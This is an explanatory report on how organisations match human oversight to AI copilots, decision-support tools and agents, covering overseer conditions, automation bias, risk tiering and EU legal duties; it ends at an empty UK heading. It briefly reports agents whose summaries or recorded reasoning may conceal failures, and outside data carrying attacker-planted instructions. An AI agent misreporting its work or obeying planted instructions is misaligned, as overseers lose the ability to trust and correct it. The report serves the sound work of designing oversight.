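# Matching human oversight to copilots, decision-support tools and AI agents

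## What is human oversight, and how do copilots, decision-support tools and agents differ?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people, called overseers, monitor an AI system, judge its outputs or actions, and can reject, reverse or stop them. Hospitals, employers, lenders and public agencies rely on human oversight to guard against errors that remain after developers have tested a system, and European Union law now requires it for some uses.

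Researchers define human oversight slightly differently. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with authority to influence how the system runs or what effects it has. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that it is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to name the overseer, train them and give them a place in its structure. They also consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an approval step that never prevents anything is ineffective, however well the organisation has documented it.

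User and overseer are roles, and one person often holds both. A radiologist who works with a diagnostic system is its user; when the same radiologist overrules a wrong reading and reports the pattern, they are overseeing it. Other people oversee the system from further away, such as a developer who watches for falling accuracy over many cases. Oversight probably matters most while the system is running, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. How long they have to do so depends heavily on the kind of system.

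### One lender, three systems

A lender might use AI in three places. A copilot drafts replies to customers' letters. A credit-scoring tool rates loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. An AI agent handles overdue accounts by writing to borrowers, offering repayment plans, changing records in the customer database and taking payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and the lender's systems stop at different stages in that sequence.

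A copilot is an AI system that drafts, summarises or suggests, while a person decides what to use and takes the action. For example, when a borrower asks for a payment holiday, the copilot drafts a reply, and a clerk reads it, edits it and sends it. Nothing reaches the borrower until the clerk acts, so the clerk has as much time to catch an error as their workload allows. If the clerk misses one, the borrower may receive a fluent, polite letter that quotes a fee the lender does not charge, or grants a holiday that the loan agreement rules out. Such errors are hard to spot because, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, generated text often has no single correct answer to check it against, and invented content looks just like fact.

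The clerk is therefore the only check on the draft, or nearly the only one. They need to be able to see that the fee is wrong, which means knowing the lender's products and where to look up the terms. They also need the authority to reject the draft. A manager who expects forty letters an hour can take away that authority in practice, even if edits are still allowed.

With a decision-support tool, the system supplies a score, ranking or recommendation about a case, and a person decides it. The lender's underwriter (the employee who rules on applications) sees a low score and the word "decline", looks at the file, and makes a decision, which the lender sends out. The underwriter can catch an error while the file is open, which may be minutes or days. After that, an error can be caught only if the applicant complains or somebody reviews the case. Wrongful refusals are hard to detect because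 the lender never finds out whether the person it turned away would have repaid.

The underwriter makes the final decision, but possibly only formally. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on what happened to each suspect, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the rating. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is in effect deciding alone. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show that officers were deferring to the tool, since they would also often agree with one that was usually right. Similarly, a careful underwriter and a passive one can look identical from outside for weeks. This is a reason to record overrides, which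 are decisions that depart from the recommendation. If the lender keeps the recommendation, the decision and the reason together, a second person can later examine whether anyone exercised judgement.

An agent plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it, and the software itself takes the last step. Suppose the collections agent credits a borrower's payment to the wrong account. The borrower's account now shows a missed instalment, so the agent adds a late fee, sends a demand and cancels the repayment plan. By the time a supervisor opens the file, four things need correcting, and the same fault may have affected hundreds of other accounts. Mitchell and colleagues describe how errors cascade through multi-step plans in this way, and how intermediate actions pile up faster than a person can meaningfully review them. They add that an agent's report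 of its work may conceal a failure, so reading an end-of-day summary is a weak check.

A supervisor may have only seconds to intervene, or no time at all, so their judgement is of little use unless the lender has built in moments to apply it. Three devices create those moments. A pause point is a defined place where the agent must wait for a person's answer, for instance before it takes a payment above a set amount. Escalation passes a decision to somebody with more authority or expertise, by a set route and within a set time, for instance when a borrower mentions a bereavement. A stop mechanism halts the agent and leaves its work in a safe state. Cutting the power is not enough, because an agent halted halfway through a transfer may have debited a borrower without crediting the loan.

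Mitchell and colleagues explain that making an agent pause for approval before every action fails because people who answer one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, a decline known as approval fatigue. Gaube and colleagues add that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents work together, in which case organisations may also need to set limits before deployment.

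### In the loop and on the loop

People who oversee AI systems are often described as "in the loop" or "on the loop". At a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg described a person as "in the loop" when they approve the system's output, and "on the loop" when they monitor its operation and can intervene (proceedings in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI also list "human-in-command", which concerns control over whether and how to use a system.

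The lender's clerk and underwriter are "in the loop" because nothing happens without them. The collections supervisor, who watches a screen of accounts, is "on the loop" and moves into it for a single step whenever the agent reaches a pause point. Neither term describes how good the oversight is, since a clerk who sends every draft unread is still formally in the loop.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

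Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective human overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient. To avert a risk, they reason, an overseer must be able to change the outcome, know that the risk exists and which action would help, have enough control over their own attention and conduct to carry that action through, and want to reduce the risk.

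An overseer lacks causal power when the stop button does not work, but can also lack it when all the controls work. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The lender would have the same problem if its software let underwriters disagree with the score but sent every disagreement to a manager who always reversed it.

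Epistemic access, the knowledge condition, fails when the overseer cannot tell what an output means or what produced it. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a scale that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and according to the EDPS, many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its results. An underwriter who sees a score of 540 but not the income figure that produced it has much the same problem. The overseer has to know enough to act well in the case at hand, but does not need perfect knowledge or an engineer's understanding of the model.

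Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the overseer's ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Their example of someone who lacks it is a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to design a system that kept the driver attentive. When the EDPS restates the four conditions, it replaces self-control with "agency" to override the system, which is hard to distinguish from causal power. I think the original version is more useful because it isolates a failure that an override button can't fix.

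Sterz and colleagues' starkest example of an overseer without fitting intentions is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system wherever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicting targets are probably a more common reason why overseers lack fitting intentions. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against welfare claims, employees were supposed to review automated debt notices. The EDPS notes that many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS also cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending decisions. Participants did not favour recommendations from a system built to be fair over those from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An underwriter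 whose bonus depends on loan volume, but who must also look out for reckless lending, faces the same conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

The four conditions come from conceptual argument, and the cases illustrate them but do not prove that they are sufficient. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The list still works well for finding what is missing from an oversight arrangement.

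### Automation bias and the two ways to be wrong

An overseer who meets the conditions at first may stop meeting them over time because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. According to Sterz and colleagues, when a system performs well, overseers rationally turn their attention to other work. Nothing bad happens for a while, and they develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A more reliable system can therefore get less scrutiny for each error it still makes.

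Even experienced professionals can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a classification suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explaining the AI's recommendations does not always prevent such errors. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations that came with simple, easily read explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

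Overseers can also reject correct output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat oversight as signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Measuring oversight this way requires both the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs or actions that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct ones rejected.

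Suppose the lender's copilot drafts 200 letters, 20 of them wrong. One clerk rejects 18 of the wrong letters and 90 of the 180 good ones, for a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 50%. A colleague rejects 16 wrong letters and 18 good ones, which gives 80% and 10%. The first clerk catches more errors, but mostly by distrusting everything. A standard measure called d′ (d-prime) makes the difference visible:

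d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first clerk scores about 1.3 and the colleague about 2.1, so the colleague is much better at telling good letters from bad. A third clerk who sends everything unread would handle 180 of the 200 letters correctly, or 90%, but would catch none of the 20 bad ones, a hit rate of zero.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out this formula for tests of people who work with AI and warns that a test scoring only hits "rewards suspicion". How suspicious an overseer ought to be depends on how much harm each mistake does. Rewriting a sound letter wastes a few minutes. Halting the collections agent for no reason may delay hundreds of repayment plans, but failing to halt it when necessary may do far more harm.

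### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) described this difficulty long before modern AI, in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers of process plants and flight decks regarded human operators as unreliable, so they automated what they could and left the operators the rest, which was mostly monitoring the machinery and taking over when it failed. Automation makes both jobs harder. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may take over as a novice, just when a fault calls for more skill than usual. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The organisation also asks the operator to check a system it installed because the system does the job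 better than the operator, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the greatest investment in training. Mitchell and colleagues think the argument now applies to AI agents, and cite early evidence that software developers grow distant from the agent-written code they must review.

### A practical division

Organisations sort AI systems into copilots, decision-support tools and agents for convenience, but real products mix these forms and change over time. A copilot that gains permission to send its own letters, for example, has become an agent. The EU's AI Act instead applies its oversight duties to systems it classes as high-risk. The seminar proceedings edited by Langer and colleagues summarise the standard as oversight commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. Because autonomy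 is only one of these factors, a scoring tool that decides who gets a loan may need stricter oversight than an agent that tidies a mailing list. Singapore, by contrast, launched a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly, which reported that the risks it addresses include unauthorised actions and automation bias.

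## How does an organisation decide what kind of oversight a system needs?

An organisation should choose oversight for each use of an AI system, because the same product can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The choice depends on what the system can do, how much harm a mistake would cause and whether a person could catch it in time. A workable procedure has five steps. Several draw on the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

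### Five steps

1. List every use of the system. The lender's copilot may draft replies to customers, summarise complaints for the board and, if somebody thinks to ask it, suggest which borrowers to chase first. Each of these needs its own entry.

2. Find who or what takes the last step before something changes for the people affected. The answer shows whether the use is a copilot, a decision-support tool or an agent. Product labels are a poor guide here. Bank of Singapore has what it calls an agentic system, which reads clients' tax filings and company reports and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. Staff check and approve the memo, so on this test the system is a copilot.

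3. List the action space, which is everything the system's tools and permissions allow, including actions nobody intends it to take. IMDA separates tools that work only in a sealed test environment from those that reach internal or external systems, and reading data from changing it. For a copilot or a scoring tool, the list should cover the data it can read and what people do with its output.

4. Rate each action for severity and reversibility. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that reversibility belongs to the action, whoever authorises it. A supervisor's signature does not make a payment easier to recall. Context can change the rating, though. IMDA gives emails to outside parties as an example of something hard to undo, while Safin and Balta treat email as reversible in a public body whose system forwards documents to the responsible department,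 where staff can correct a misdirected one.

5. Ask whether a person could realistically review the action at that point. Besides the knowledge and the power to act that Sterz and colleagues require, overseers must be able to see what the system is doing in time to intervene, as Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They also need enough hours in the day. If the collections agent takes 900 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, the lender needs 30 hours of review daily. Checking only the 40 largest payments would take 80 minutes.

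The answers lead to one of seven outcomes.

| Who or what takes the last step | Other answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Errors do little harm | Copilot or decision-support oversight, with a competent user and occasional sample checks |
| A person | Errors could do serious harm, and the person can realistically find them | The same, plus protected time for each case, recorded reasons and a second review of samples |
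| A person | The person cannot realistically find errors | Improve the conditions for review, or treat the system as if it acted alone |
| Software | Low severity, easy to reverse | Let the agent act, and audit samples afterwards |
| Software | Serious or hard to reverse, and review is realistic | Make the agent wait for approval |
| Software | Serious or hard to reverse, and review is not realistic | Restrict the system, then rate it again |
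| Either | The remaining risk is still too high, or restriction defeats the purpose | Do not deploy |

An organisation can restrict a system by reducing the actions it can take until those left are safe to leave unsupervised or few enough to review. Safin and Balta describe three ways to do this. The organisation can remove a tool. It can "fence" a tool so that the tool rejects any request outside set limits. The lender, for example, could build a £200 ceiling into the payment tool. The organisation can also stage the agent's changes, so that each one stays provisional until somebody commits it. IMDA likewise prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may not follow.

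Some uses remain too risky even after an organisation restricts the system. IMDA tells organisations to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and notes that conventional software with fixed rules suits some tasks better than an agent. It also advises against deploying OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. Suppose the lender wants an agent to decide which borrowers in hardship lose their repayment plans. If nobody could check those decisions at the expected volume, and an agent that only flagged cases would save no work, the lender should leave the decisions to its staff.

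### Risk factors in the Singapore framework

IMDA divides its risk factors into those that affect the impact of a failure and those that affect its likelihood. Impact depends on:

- the domain and use case, including how much error it tolerates and how many important processes rely on the agent
- access to sensitive data, especially if the agent has a memory that persists between sessions
- access to external systems, which the agent could leak data to or overload with requests
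- the scope of its actions, meaning whether it can change data or only read it, and how many different things it can do
- the reversibility of those actions, which is poor when they trigger further obligations, such as a contract.

Likelihood depends on:

- the agent's autonomy, since one that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure
- the complexity of the task
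- access to external systems again, because outside data may contain instructions planted by an attacker
- whether an outside supplier provides or runs the agent, which limits what the organisation can see and control
- the complexity of the whole system, for instance where several agents hand work to each other.

The lender's collections agent raises concern on every impact factor. But IMDA gives no weights and says the list is incomplete, so two careful assessors could rate the same agent differently. Adding up the factors would also be a mistake, since one irreversible action can outweigh several reassuring factors. The list omits whether human review is feasible, although a company in one of the framework's case studies made that one of the three questions it asked.

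### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent built on its own product, Hero. The agent reads every request from staff, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

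Tier 1 covers 60% of tickets, including password resets, access requests and status questions. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or pushes back until the problem is solved. No engineer takes part. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly.

Tier 2, which holds 30%, includes updates to the chart of accounts (the list of categories in a company's books) and failed connections between systems. Mistakes in this tier are moderately severe and only partly reversible. The agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies a probable cause and writes up a proposed fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before the agent carries it out.

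The agent is not involved in the remaining 10%, which covers live software releases, security changes and permission changes. Dayos says it will reconsider specific Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use.

This case study is Dayos's account of its own product. Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rates or audit findings. The percentages are shares of tickets, so they don't show how the risk divides between tiers.

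The sorting can also underrate the harm an action could cause. Dayos describes every Tier 1 action as reversible, with no lasting damage from errors, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will not recover whatever the impostor has copied. The impostor would confirm the agent's proposal, and an audit might not find the mistake for days. The audit also relies partly on the agent's recorded reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain what an agent did. A stricter rating would account for what somebody could do with the result of an action before anyone reversed it.

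Even so, the basic design is sound. Dayos decided in advance which work the agent would never do, and had its engineers focus on the 30% of tickets where their judgement could change the result.

### Sorting by class, autonomy level or single action

Dayos sorted types of work, but other organisations sort whole agents by how independently they operate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

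| Level | User's role | What the user does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | High-stakes work that needs expertise |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any time | Tasks the agent cannot do reliably, or that people want to practise |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take over directly | Long tasks that depend on the user's knowledge |
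| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | Work with many low-stakes decisions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and has only an emergency off-switch | Closed environments, or tasks that human intervention makes worse |

Feng and colleagues illustrate that autonomy is a design decision by taking one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request, through all five levels. At level 1 it suggests search terms while the user researches a report, and at level 5 it delivers the finished report alone. They also propose a test in which an evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement one level at a time until the agent reaches a set success rate. This identifies the least involvement the agent needs to do the job, but the organisation may need more to keep it safe.

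Levels are most useful to an organisation with many agents. The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels that also reflect permissions and data, according to its case study in the IMDA framework. Agents at low levels get a light review, those at middle levels get an impact assessment, and those at high levels go to specialists in the company's systems. A common scale can also support regulation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five user roles, cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent.

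However, a user's role is a poor guide to what an agent can damage. An agent that books meeting rooms and one that moves money may both be at level 4, so Safin and Balta add a second scale for what the agent can reach. It runs from drafting with supplied text, through reading outside sources, to making final submissions and payments.

Sorting by individual action is more precise. The collections agent could send routine reminders without approval, need approval to take a payment, and be unable to close an account. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence of reliability in another. However, actions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. For example, an agent that can read a borrower's file and send emails could leak the file. The list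 of actions also becomes unmanageable for an agent that operates a browser, since it can do nearly anything a person could do there.

Sorting by class is the quickest of these methods, and anyone who knows the workflow can do it. It also covers scoring tools, which fit awkwardly on a scale of agent autonomy because they take no actions. Most importantly, it helps the organisation identify the likely failure and so decide whether to spend its money on expert users, records of overrides or ways to stop the system. It does not show how strict the oversight should be. For most organisations, it makes sense to choose the type of oversight by class and set its strictness by action. They can leave autonomy levels until they have too many agents to track one by one.

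### Systems that do not fit one class

A general-purpose assistant can be used for many different tasks. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets government bodies either treat a product such as Microsoft Copilot as a single use, with the controls that its riskiest use requires, or assess each use separately. Under the second option, each use has its own accountable owner, and an entry in the register if it falls within the policy. A single set of strict controls is simpler to run, but staff who must justify even minor edits will soon stop taking the controls seriously. Separate assessment avoids this problem, provided staff notice when they move from one use to another. The lender might have one rule for tidying prose and another for anything that names a borrower, because staff can tell those apart without consulting a policy.

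A copilot can become an agent without any change to its model. At the public body that Safin and Balta describe, the system could read records and classify incoming documents. Once the developers added a tool for sending email, it could also act on its classifications. The lender should repeat all five steps before it lets its copilot send letters, and can hold each letter in an outbox for an hour so that it can still be stopped.

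The hardest system to classify is one whose recommendations people always follow. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) rate a system on its influence, which is how much its output counts against other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision, including whether anyone would detect the error before it did harm. Loan approval rates high on both, while appointment scheduling has medium influence and low consequence. An underwriter who follows every score gives the tool high influence, regardless of who makes the decision under the lender's policy. The ratings are more useful than the paper's oversight labels, because it puts credit approval under "human-in-the-loop" in one passage and "human-in-command" in another.

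The lender should then return to step five and check whether the underwriter has the time, evidence and authority to reach a different answer. If so, a second review of sampled cases can show whether the underwriter is right to keep agreeing with the tool. If the underwriter lacks any of the three, the software is making the decisions, which can have legal consequences. The lender could then provide what is missing, or limit the tool as it would an agent, for instance by letting it approve small loans but never refuse one.

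### When to classify a system again

A classification is valid only while the answers it was based on stay true. IMDA recommends a review after technical changes such as a model update or a modified tool, changes in the business or its environment, unusual or worsening performance, or new legal requirements. Minor changes get a lighter review, a new model or a change in autonomy gets a full one, and changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment. Feng and colleagues similarly propose certificates that would state an agent's maximum autonomy and would lapse when its tools or surroundings changed.

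IMDA gives refinements to a prompt as an example of a minor change, but it also says that an agent's autonomy depends largely on its instructions, so one new sentence telling the agent to use its judgement may matter more than a model update. Review may also stop being realistic when the software hasn't changed, for example if the number of cases doubles or the only underwriter who understands the score resigns.

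### Earned autonomy

Reclassification can also loosen oversight. Researchers, AI developers and government safety institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 proposed that organisations relax approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates its reliability. An agent would start under close supervision, and developers would use performance data to decide when to give it more autonomy. The participants acknowledged that governance rules have not kept pace with how organisations grant and adjust autonomy.

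*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for each skill. The agent first produces drafts in isolation, then proposes outputs for a person to approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To decide on promotion, the organisation divides the agent's outputs into consecutive, non-overlapping batches and calculates for each:

correction rate = outputs that needed correction ÷ outputs in the batch

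Promotion requires both a low rate and a person's explicit authorisation. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, a set proportion of outputs must also pass that test.

The quality test matters because a correction rate depends partly on how carefully the reviewer checks. Suppose the collections agent gets 20 of 400 letters wrong. An alert supervisor corrects 16 of them, a rate of 4%, while a tired one corrects 4, a rate of 1%. If the threshold for promotion is 2%, the agent qualifies for less oversight only under the tired supervisor. The lender should therefore base promotion on a sample of letters that someone else has checked independently.

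The organisation should also test the system on whole tasks. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the chance that an agent completes *n* dependent steps without error as *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success at each step, assuming that the steps fail independently. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would complete a 20-step task correctly only about 82% of the time. Real failures may cluster in the same difficult cases, and more tasks would then succeed than the formula predicts, so it is safer to measure the success rate on whole tasks than to calculate it.

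Evidence also goes out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets a rule that past observations count towards wider authority only if they still apply to the agent in its proposed new role. It may be reasonable to reduce an agent's authority faster than to extend it. *Soei* (2026) proposes levels for coding agents, which an agent loses automatically when tests or live results cross a threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

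The public body with the document-sorting system made a similar choice. Staff could approve each classification before the system sent the email, but as accuracy improved, the designers left this step out of the live version. The system now refers a document to an expert only when its confidence is low. Safin and Balta give no accuracy figures for the decision, and experts won't check any errors the system makes with high confidence. The body can probably tolerate those errors because a misdirected document is usually easy to forward.

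Earned autonomy works best for frequent actions that do little harm, because rare ones generate too little evidence. After 300 actions in a row without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. An agent that closes ten accounts a month would need two and a half years to reach 300, and the lender would probably have replaced the model by then. Jarmak keeps a set of actions that always require approval, however good the agent's record, and for the lender, closing an account belongs among them.

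## What do laws and standards require of the people who oversee AI?

Two kinds of law govern human oversight in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Data-protection law requires safeguards for decisions about individuals when no person takes a meaningful part in them. If the lender has borrowers in both the EU and the UK, it has to comply with the AI Act, the EU's data-protection rules and the UK's own version, which Parliament has recently loosened.

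### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems intended for the uses listed in Annex III.

The lender's credit-scoring tool is high-risk because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The copilot that drafts letters is not on the list. The collections agent probably isn't either, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. However, it could harm more borrowers in an hour than the other two systems.

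The lender cannot take its scoring tool off the high-risk list by having an underwriter sign every decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that, in the European Commission's view, a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, this is because a person's involvement does not change the system's purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight cannot exempt a system from the category.

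This position comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also regards a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes those uses.

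A deployer can also become a provider, for instance by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. Likewise, if the lender's staff set up a general-purpose assistant to rank loan applications, the lender would have to design the oversight as well as carry it out.

### The five abilities in Article 14

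Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The German technology association VDE explains in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The system must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

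Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. Understanding matters most with a copilot, because its user is often the only person who checks a draft. Monitoring matters most with an agent, because its faults can build up over many steps that nobody has read.

Under the Act, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act specifically mentions systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, so this ability matters most for decision-support tools. VDE summarises the requirement as "prevention of automation bias", but the Act requires only awareness, and an underwriter can be aware of automation bias and still follow every score.

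Article 14's provision on correctly interpreting output also matters mainly for decision-support tools. An underwriter who sees a score of 540 needs to know whether that is low for this kind of borrower and whether missing data lowered it. A letter drafted by a copilot needs little interpretation, but the clerk may have difficulty finding out whether it is true, which this provision barely addresses.

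Overseers must also be able to decide against using the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A clerk can delete a copilot's draft. With a decision-support tool, the ability to override is the core of oversight, and it depends as much on managers who tolerate disagreement as on having an override button. Reversal is hardest with an agent. If the collections agent has already sent a demand or taken a payment, the lender needs to roll back the action by undoing what it can and compensating for the rest.

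The fifth ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This matters mostly for agents. A clerk can simply close a copilot's window, but whoever stops the collections agent has to make sure that no transfer is left half finished.

Under Article 14, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For all other systems, the Act sets no number of overseers, no minimum time for each case and no target for the share of errors they catch.

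### What deployers owe their overseers

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

Competence and training correspond roughly to Sterz and colleagues' knowledge condition, and authority corresponds to causal power. The Act does not directly address their other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions. For example, a lender could train and authorise an underwriter and still pay a bonus for every loan approved. "Support" might cover reasonable caseloads and targets, but the Act does not define the term.

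Banks that use AI for credit checks must also assess its impact on fundamental rights, according to VDE's guide to deployers' duties. Before a bank first uses a high-risk scoring tool, it must describe in the written assessment how it will carry out human oversight.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the broadest of these duties and also the weakest. It applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, so it covers both the clerk who uses the copilot and the supervisor who watches the collections agent. When it took effect in February 2025, organisations had to do their best to ensure staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations no longer have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. One reason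 the European Union gives for the change is the burden on smaller companies. Employers must still take account of what their staff already know, where they use the system and whom it affects, so showing everyone the same generic video would be hard to defend.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26, without changing their wording, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

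| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025; present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the lender never significantly redesigns its present scoring tool, the tool could remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely.

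The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification. A Commission page, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists further guidelines planned for 2026 on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. The Digital Omnibus adds a requirement that the Commission issue guidance on Article 26.

### When a score counts as the decision

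Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

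Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee confirm every result. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice went further in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for information about her data, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

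The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and its effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender generally could not.

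The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Its test concerns reliance rather than accuracy, so a supplier may fall under Article 22 even if its score is excellent and lenders have good reasons to follow it. The lender and the supplier were separate companies in this case. If a lender calculates the score itself, the question is instead whether its underwriter takes a real part in the decision. Both the strength of reliance and the underwriter's part depend on what happens in practice, so the lender's written policy doesn't settle either.

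### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

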